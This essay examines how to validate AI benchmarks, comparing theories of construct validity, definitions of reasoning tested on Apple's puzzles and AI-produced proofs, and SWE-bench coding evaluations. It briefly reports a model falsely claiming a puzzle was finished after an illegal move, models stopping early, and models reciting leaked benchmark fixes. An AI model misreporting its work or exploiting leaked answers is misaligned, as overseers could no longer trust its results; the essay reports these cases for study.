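4. The decision goes from handling claims well to being the right purchase. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions from Kane: the rule for deciding should reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly, and not have worse side effects than the alternatives.

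The insurer could be right about everything up to the last step and still make a bad purchase, for example if the model's mistakes mostly affect elderly claimants. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a sound interpretation of a score doesn't justify using the score. Objecting to a particular use also doesn't show that the interpretation is wrong.

On this account, two stakeholders can easily both be right, because each makes a different argument. The insurer's argument might fail at extrapolation, while a researcher who only wants to know which of two training methods does better on this type of question has a good argument. They would contradict each other only if they disagreed about a step that both arguments share, such as whether the answer key is correct.

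The account is less helpful when two people say that the model "reasons" but mean different things. Each can list the evidence for that conclusion, but the steps they list don't define reasoning. Kane accepts that claims about abstract constructs typically need a network as well.

### A cause inside the model

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. They think researchers should spend less time correlating an attribute with other attributes and more time studying how it affects the scores.

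Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh also complain that people have worked on how to find out whether a test is valid and when to use its scores, but neglected what it means for a test to be valid. This helps explain why the accounts often seem to address different questions. Kane describes how to defend a conclusion, while Borsboom and his colleagues describe a fact about the test that may hold whether or not anyone can defend it. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) still treats validity as a property of the test, namely whether it is sensitive to variation in the attribute.

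The causal account explains particularly well why test scores can track a capability without measuring it. Suppose that larger models are better than smaller ones at both vocabulary and logic puzzles. Scores on a vocabulary test would then track reasoning scores closely, but the test wouldn't measure reasoning. A supporter of networks can reply that a richer network would reveal the difference, for example by predicting what happens when a developer trains a model on vocabulary alone. This reply is fair, but it relies on an experiment about causes.

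The ideal evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning would come from finding whatever in the model does the reasoning, disrupting it, and seeing scores fall only on the items that need reasoning. Researchers are a long way from this. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes what they have found inside language models as fragmentary. The mechanisms identified so far mostly concern narrow things such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge or facts about Paris.

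This account leaves the least room for two stakeholders to both be right. If they mean the same attribute by "reasoning", it either causes the differences in scores or it doesn't, regardless of how they want to use the scores. If they mean different attributes, they can both be right only if both attributes exist and affect the scores. This account appeals to people who worry that developers will pick convenient definitions, because a definition can't make a test valid unless it describes something real.

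But there may be no attribute of the right kind to measure. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true (roughly, the view that good theories can describe real things that nobody can observe). *Deconstructing the construct* (Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues), which Borsboom co-wrote, treats psychological attributes as systems of observable variables that affect one another, with no need for a common cause behind them. Reasoning in a model might be like that. Planning could help the model keep track of steps, and keeping track of steps could help it notice mistakes, without any separate ability called "reasoning".

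### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best of the three for language models. His main objection to the causal account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning.

Freiesleben considers two replies its defenders could make. They could say that if models have no such attribute, nobody should claim to measure it. He finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. Alternatively, they could identify the capability with the behaviour. But doing well on reasoning tasks doesn't cause a model to do well on tasks about other people's beliefs, even if the two go together, so this version describes much the same web of associations as a network does.

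He complains that Messick and Kane offer little on what the construct is. When the meaning of "reasoning" is in dispute, he thinks researchers should clarify it first.

Freiesleben also argues that networks should be easier to build for AI than for people. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but running another benchmark on the same model is easy. But estimating a correlation reliably also requires many test-takers, and Desai and colleagues had 53 models, while a study of human abilities might have thousands of people. Models from the same developer are also often closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

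He illustrates his procedure with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework in modern psychological testing. The theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real thing or a convenient summary, but the procedure doesn't depend on the answer.

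The procedure has four steps:

1. Set out the network before writing any tests. In CHC, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. Freiesleben adds two expected relationships to keep the example simple: reasoning should go with working memory, and should be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. An item for sequences might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?, with 21 as the right answer. The makers have to justify their choice of items and scoring rule, and check that models haven't seen the items. They should also check that their scores agree with those from another sequence benchmark built independently. Someone who wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms has to check that they predict success at that.
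3. Combine the task scores into a score for each capability, then see whether the capabilities correlate across models as the network predicts.
4. If they don't, find out whether the benchmarks or the network should change.

Most benchmark makers write a test of "reasoning" as a whole without first setting out the network. Freiesleben notes that psychologists consider this bad practice because it is easy to leave out part of the construct. If benchmark makers started with the network, they would at least have to list the parts.

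It also forces them to choose the weights, which matter here as much as they did for Python and Go. CHC was built on studies of how people's abilities vary together. Those studies are a principled basis for weights, but not the only one. A company that makes scheduling software could reasonably give planning more weight. On Freiesleben's view, it would then be using a slightly different concept of reasoning, and it should say so.

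### When the theory and the scores disagree

Freiesleben works through this example without running it on any models, so nobody yet knows how well CHC would fit them. He notes that some studies may conflict with CHC. They suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, whereas CHC predicts that the two should rise and fall together. One of these studies, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), itself uses CHC to judge how close AI is to general intelligence.

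A result like this doesn't show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Their example was a set of signs in people's responses to inkblots that were supposed to go with paranoia. If the signs are no more common in paranoid patients, the researchers know only that the connection between the signs and the theory of paranoia is unreliable, and either could be at fault.

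The working memory test could be bad because it was designed for people, who can't look back at what they have just heard. The reasoning test could be bad because the models had seen the questions. Or both tests could be fine, and reasoning in language models may not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but researchers who always blame the test could go on replacing benchmarks until one gives the result the theory predicts.

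Cronbach and Meehl also warn against privately deciding that a theory is wrong when test results contradict it. They write that "this way lies delusion" unless the test maker goes on to use a better theory. Anyone who changes the network after seeing the results has to collect new data to test the new version. Otherwise the theory may just describe the peculiarities of the first set of results.

Changing the network also changes the meaning of a word like "reasoning". This is a problem for Freiesleben, who wants to start from a human theory because people naturally interpret the word as they would for another person. If researchers revise the network to fit language models, the public will misread a high reasoning score. If they keep the human network although it doesn't fit, the public will expect the wrong things of the model. Researchers can reduce the problem to some extent by publishing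 where models depart from the human pattern. It is more useful for a buyer to know that a model reasons well but may not remember well than to have a single score under either definition.

### Should AI take human tests?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* is the title of a 2025 paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, and there is a good case for that position. Psychologists validate human tests on people, and the results may not carry over to a different kind of test-taker. Repeating a long list of digits is a reasonable test of memory for people because they have to hold the digits in their heads. A language model that still has the list in its input can copy it, so the same test may measure something else. Models may also have been trained on the questions and answers of published human tests.

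Freiesleben agrees with much of this. He says established intelligence tests can guide the design of benchmarks, but he doesn't think researchers can simply adopt them, partly because of leaked questions. He wants to borrow the theory instead. Freiesleben and Zezulka would borrow less. They agree with Sühr and colleagues that researchers shouldn't just give human tests to language models, and they doubt whether anyone understands these models well enough to compare their "cognition" with people's. But they think the methods psychologists use to check their tests carry over well.

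The case for borrowing the methods is the strongest, because they can show when a human theory doesn't apply. The case for borrowing the tests is weak unless someone validates them again on models. Whether to borrow the theory is an open empirical question, and the evidence so far is not very encouraging. If CHC fitted language models, a general factor should raise all their scores, but scores on reasoning tasks should still correlate more with each other than with scores on knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues did not find this pattern. However, they used existing benchmarks that were not designed around CHC, so their results are not a fair test of the theory.

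AI-specific tests have their own problem, which is what to call the result. If their makers call it "reasoning", readers will assume the human meaning even if the makers don't intend it. A new word would avoid this, but a newspaper reader or a judge wouldn't know what it meant.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Few people who use benchmark scores will build a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues, like Freiesleben and Zezulka, offer a more practical method in the tradition of Messick and Kane. The user starts with a claim, works out what evidence is required to support it, and narrows the claim if the evidence falls short.

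Salaudeen and colleagues begin by asking whether a claim concerns a construct or something that people can measure directly, and whether that is the same thing that the benchmark measured. They work through the possibilities with GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer questions of this type | The questions cover the subjects well, and the result holds in other settings |
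| The model can answer scientific questions in general | Scores also predict results on other science exams |
| The model can diagnose patients | Scores predict accurate diagnoses, or a network connects scientific reasoning to medical reasoning |
| The model has general reasoning ability | All of the above kinds of evidence, plus evidence that GPQA measures reasoning and not just knowledge |

Freiesleben and Zezulka break a claim into a chain of smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. Their example is ImageNet, where the error rate of the best image classifiers fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They ask whether this meant computers had got better at classifying images in general. When researchers rebuilt the dataset from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also changed little on other image benchmarks,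 though scores often dropped sharply.

ImageNet's scoring rule was also odd, because a model could make five guesses at each image's one correct label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which models classify images better, but not of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

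They apply the same caution to low scores. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes for teenagers from disadvantaged families, using data collected since their birth. All of them did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The safer conclusion is that predictions from the data typically available will be poor, not that such outcomes are unpredictable by nature. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each, and later interviews revealed important facts that the survey had missed. For example, one child did better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family. People who infer from a low benchmark score that AI can't reason need to rule out similar explanations.

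The two frameworks differ most in how they treat useful predictions that nobody can explain. Salaudeen and colleagues accept them, even where experts can't agree on what the test measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka put more weight on explaining why the benchmark is a good example of the wider task, which is slower but gives users some idea of when the prediction might stop working. Unexplained predictions are usually enough for a company that can keep checking its own results, but a regulator who sets a threshold for models that don't exist yet can't check in advance and needs more explanation.

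Both frameworks still require a theory to support the claim that a model reasons. Salaudeen and colleagues call an explicit network for AI capabilities vital but still missing. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory that explains what the construct is and how it relates to other constructs, though they say this is easier to ask for than to provide. Without such a theory, a company can show that a model handles its insurance claims well, but it will have much more trouble showing that the model does so by reasoning.

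## Reasoning: rival definitions and rival verdicts

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the leading "reasoning models", which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, of a conjecture that had been open for 47 years. The two results look like evidence for opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason. The models had improved a great deal in between, but the conclusions also rest on different definitions of reasoning.

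### Three definitions in use

Some people define reasoning by the answers it produces. By this definition, a model reasons well if it gets hard problems right, and testing it further means giving it harder ones. Most mathematics benchmarks work this way. The definition suits people who want the answer itself, such as a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true.

Other people define reasoning by the process, so that a right answer counts only if the steps are valid. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) take this view in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They say they wanted to assess how models understand problems, explore solutions and carry out logical steps. They compare themselves to a teacher who sets integrals to be done by hand. Software could solve them instantly, but the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands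 the method.

A third group defines reasoning by robustness. A model that solves GSM8K's cookie problem should still succeed when Beth becomes Ahmed, when four batches become six, or when someone adds a sentence about the colour of the oven. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns GSM8K problems into templates that can generate many such versions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, argues in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that reasoning models still can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of example they were trained on. People who use this definition mostly want to distinguish reasoning from memory and to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

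### What it means for a model to "try"

Whichever definition people choose, they still have to infer what a model can do from what it did. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* illustrates the problem with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may still get a vase wrong because the room is dark. Getting every vase right wouldn't show that he had the ability if he had already seen them all with their labels.

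Their solution adapts an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, the model must, under some set of background conditions, succeed across a range of suitable questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is "trying" to do a task by changing the input. The output should change when the difference matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. Trying in this sense doesn't require a will or an intention. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the user writes "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model still gives the right answer, but it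 would give the same one for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. A wrong answer can also count as trying, as long as it depends on the parts of the input that matter to the task.

An evaluator who follows this account goes through four steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and generate many questions.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that aren't attempts at the task, using a test chosen in advance.
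4. Check whether the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. If it does, it has the capability.

The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, any content filters, and any tools. Changing them can change the verdict. Harding and Sharadin consider a model that answers correctly only because it has memorised its training data. It lacks the general capability but has a narrower one in a workplace where nobody asks it anything new. Similarly, a model can't produce hate speech in a product with a perfect content filter, though it could without the filter.

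On this account, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failure under one set shows only that those conditions didn't bring it out. Fair comparisons may therefore need prompts tailored to each model. HELM used the same prompts for every model by design, and Harding and Sharadin think this confuses equal treatment with an equal chance to show a capability.

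On this account, if an irrelevant sentence changes a model's answer to the cookie problem, the output fails the test for trying, so the evaluator would discard it. Oddly, a fragile reasoner would then count as one that rarely tries, not as one that tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by warning against confident claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Evaluators should publish how many outputs they discarded, because a high success rate on the few that remain could be very misleading.

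### Which changes are irrelevant?

The test for trying also depends on someone deciding which changes matter, and *GSM-Symbolic* shows how hard that can be. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. The score of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65 points. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

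*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell much as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the problems. In one rejected problem, some items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, which leaves two prices that might apply. In one approved problem, the added detail was that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On the approved problems, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

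This is good but not conclusive evidence that many of the supposed failures were reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. The clauses were not Apple's, and a language model judging which clauses are fair may favor the ones that language models find easy. A second model doing the same check kept 36% of the problems, three times as many as the first, but the drop disappeared on its selection too.

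The smaller drops from changing names and numbers are also in doubt. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. It found that the reported drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, though it also identified some specific ways models fail.

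### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* tried to avoid such ambiguities by using puzzles with exact rules, which could be made larger without changing the rules. There were four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
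- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones.

| Puzzle | Size (N) | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 | Beginning at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
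| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from three pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N | Varied widely (30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 with normal settings) |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" on and DeepSeek-R1, with their ordinary counterparts. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. A program checked every move, and any legal route to the goal counted as a success.

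On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write out less reasoning, though they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

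Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers. Their test combines the process and robustness definitions, because a model must make every move legally and keep doing so as the puzzle grows. They acknowledged that puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning.

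### Faults in the test

Some of the criticism applies under any definition of reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had used these unsolvable puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They say their findings stand because the models already mostly failed at three pairs.

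Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the scoring accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so models that followed the instructions may have spent effort on a requirement that didn't affect their score.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because, with four seats, one pair can row back and forth and bring over another pair each time, so the model only has to find this pattern and repeat it. Still, it made up to 200 correct moves in a row, so the length of a solution can't fully explain the failures on other puzzles.

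Lawsen estimated that a Hanoi move takes 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token output limit is enough for 12 or 13 disks. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reached a similar limit and said that it matched Apple's results, but the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Lawsen recognised this mismatch and argued instead that the models were choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

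On Harding and Sharadin's account, that response isn't an attempt to list the moves, and the evaluator should discard it instead of marking it wrong. But in many other failures, the model did attempt the task. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made an illegal move on move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, carried on, and reported at move 63 that it had finished. The seven-disk puzzle takes 127 moves, and 63 is the right number for six disks.

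Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did even worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi and never ran out. Output limits don't explain most of the collapse, though they were a reasonable suspicion.

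Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets *m* moves right in a row with probability *p*^*m*. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete a 13-disk puzzle only about 44% of the time. They argue that one might expect this collapse from a good but imperfect model.

But the published results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time. Instead, from eight disks upwards, almost all the solutions it explored in its reasoning were wrong. It also made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100). Errors must have become more frequent as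 the puzzle grew, which is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues claimed.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen's best-known objection concerns the definition. He asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. In his view, the models understood the puzzle, and Apple had measured their ability to write out every move.

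Khan and colleagues went further and let models run code. Without code, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes answered that solvable River Crossing puzzles were "logically impossible", but when it could run code it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it tested the plan, detected the failure and found another. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also produced a flawed plan but ran it without detecting the flaw. These are demonstrations on single puzzles, so they show that such results are possible but don't establish how often they occur.

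Shojaee and colleagues reply that the solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct program reveals little about understanding. This is a strong reply to the Hanoi experiment, because the standard program appears in many textbooks. Based on Harding and Sharadin's test, one could check this by changing a rule so that the textbook program no longer works, for example by banning moves directly between the two outer pegs, and seeing whether the model changes its program correctly.

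The reply is weaker as a general argument against programs. Writing a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle also takes valid steps, and it requires the model to state a method that works at every size. Someone who defines reasoning by its process could easily regard such a program as better evidence of reasoning than a long list of moves. Apple's finding that models fail even when given the algorithm suggests that the puzzles largely measure reliable execution. *LEAD* (2026) tests execution explicitly by putting the best strategy in the prompt for both Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, so the model only has to carry it out.

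Whether execution is part of reasoning depends on the purpose of the test. Most people would say that someone who knows the method for Tower of Hanoi but slips at move 40 understands the puzzle. But a hospital that wants a model to follow a 200-step protocol without software would care about a similar slip.

Harding and Sharadin's account doesn't settle whether what a model does with tools counts as its own capability. They include tools among the background conditions, so what o4-mini does with Python would count. But they also say that a sufficiently complex arrangement of tools makes a new model, in which case the capability belongs to the whole system. An evaluator has to choose between these readings and state which one they used. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends that any description of a capability specify the tools, the surrounding software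 and the method for choosing words.

The evidence doesn't fully support either side. Without tools, the 2025 models that researchers tested could not reliably list the moves for Tower of Hanoi beyond about eight disks, and this held across several prompts, output budgets and sampling settings. This doesn't show that the models couldn't reason. Nobody appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on all four puzzles, so the finding may be out of date.

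### Do the definitions rank models differently?

The disagreement matters most to a buyer if it changes which model ranks highest. The obvious way to check is to run the same models on a test built from each definition and compare the rankings, but nobody seems to have published such a study in 2025 or 2026.

The closest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems scored by the final answer. Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

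That could mean that reasoning models have a larger advantage on harder problems, or that the older questions had leaked. Shojaee and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they noted that people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower.

On the puzzles, the models' ranking depended on puzzle size. A test with only small puzzles could have put the ordinary model first, and a test with medium ones would have put the reasoning model first. Size also mattered when models had tools. In Khan and colleagues' demonstration, GPT-4o and o4-mini both solved River Crossing with up to five pairs, and their results differed only at 20. These comparisons involve very few models, so they show that the ranking can change with the test, but not how often it does.

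### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture that AI proved in November 2026, concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas differ only in their signs, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant of a large table is quick to compute, while every known method of computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists.

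*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI released its own proof, which took a different route, less than four hours later.

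This settles the question under the answer definition, because the problem was extremely hard, the models solved it, and they couldn't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. Harding and Sharadin had listed mathematical discovery among the capabilities that may never have a good benchmark, since nobody can write the answer key in advance. Lean removes part of that difficulty because it can check a proof that nobody has seen before. People don't have to check 73,000 lines, but they still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, much as they have to confirm that a test fits its definition.

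The proofs also largely satisfy the process definition. A model can get the right number on GSM8K by bad reasoning, but in a proof the steps are the answer, and Lean has checked every one. Human readers can also find such proofs worth studying. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks trying to understand OpenAI's proof of another famous conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, and studied it closely with other specialists.

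How the models found the proofs remains open, because a finished proof doesn't record the false starts or how many mistakes Lean caught along the way. Requiring every step of the search to be sound is a very demanding standard, and checking it would require seeing the working. Mathematicians also make false starts, which they leave out of their papers, and they are still considered able to reason.

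Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Claude's 73,000 lines show that a model can now write complex code, but they don't show whether the same model could list the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi unaided. If it couldn't, that would be a good reason to stop treating the puzzle as a test of the skills mathematics requires.

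The proofs do least to satisfy the definition of reasoning as robustness, though there have been too many of them to put down to luck. In September 2026, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company formulated its results fully in Lean. But to estimate a success rate from a list of solved problems, people would also need to know which other problems the same models attempted, how many attempts they had and how often they failed. They could also make small changes to a problem that a model has solved and see whether it can solve the new version.

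The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen saw how much the conditions of a test matter. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, and the stronger version became one of his favourite open problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls that he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress. About a month later, a researcher sent him OpenAI's write-up of a proof. A better model, more attempts or better tools could each explain the difference. If Yuen had published his trial as a test of whether AI could solve the problem, his report would have been correct about one model under his conditions, but anyone who read it as a limit on AI would have been wrong within weeks.

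## Coding: tests passed, changes accepted and work saved

"Coding" is easier to define than "reasoning" because people who ask whether a model can code usually have a job in mind for it, though not always the same job. A company comparing two versions of its model wants results a computer can score easily, so it checks whether the model's code passes automated tests. The people who run a software project want to know whether they could accept the code and maintain it for years. An employer who pays for AI tools wants programmers to finish sooner. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

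### How a SWE-bench item works

The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023), uses automated tests. Its items come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. Someone else writes a change to address it and submits that change as a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change, or make it part of the project.

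One item concerns an issue reported in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django wrongly accepted usernames that ended with a line break. The human fix replaced one symbol in each of two lines of code. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

The makers of SWE-bench built the items in three steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from popular projects written in Python.
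2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's own test files.
3. They ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept the item only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

SWE-bench has 2,294 items. To score a model's change, a program runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and older tests that check that nothing else has broken. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if they all pass. The SWE-bench website gives the first system's score, in October 2023, as 1.96%.

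The method is cheap to run, uses real problems, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion for marking. Its weakness is that a programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items and remove those with unclear issues or unfair tests. The remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to announce progress. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes this human check as a fourth step in building the items. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes versions that other teams made with more programming languages or with pictures.

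The score also depends on the setup. The research organisation Epoch AI describes its setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch tells the model not to edit the tests, cuts off internet access, and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human fix. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the software that connects models to the test computer and raised the limits on how much models could write. The same models then scored significantly higher.

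### Faulty tests and leaked fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that same month. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have already seen some of the answers.

OpenAI checked the tests for 138 items that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 items. Flaws are expected to be more common among items that models keep failing, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, those 82 items make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

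Tests that were too strict affected 35.5% of the items OpenAI reviewed. In one item, the issue asks that a diagram tool show the data types programmers have declared. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things the issue didn't ask for. In one of these, the issue describes a missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed.

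The first evidence of leaked answers came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's working showed that it had recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every item. All three could recite details of some items. Given only the item's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix, down to the line numbers.

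This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the items, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. GPT-5 also had access to the answers while asking the questions, although a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

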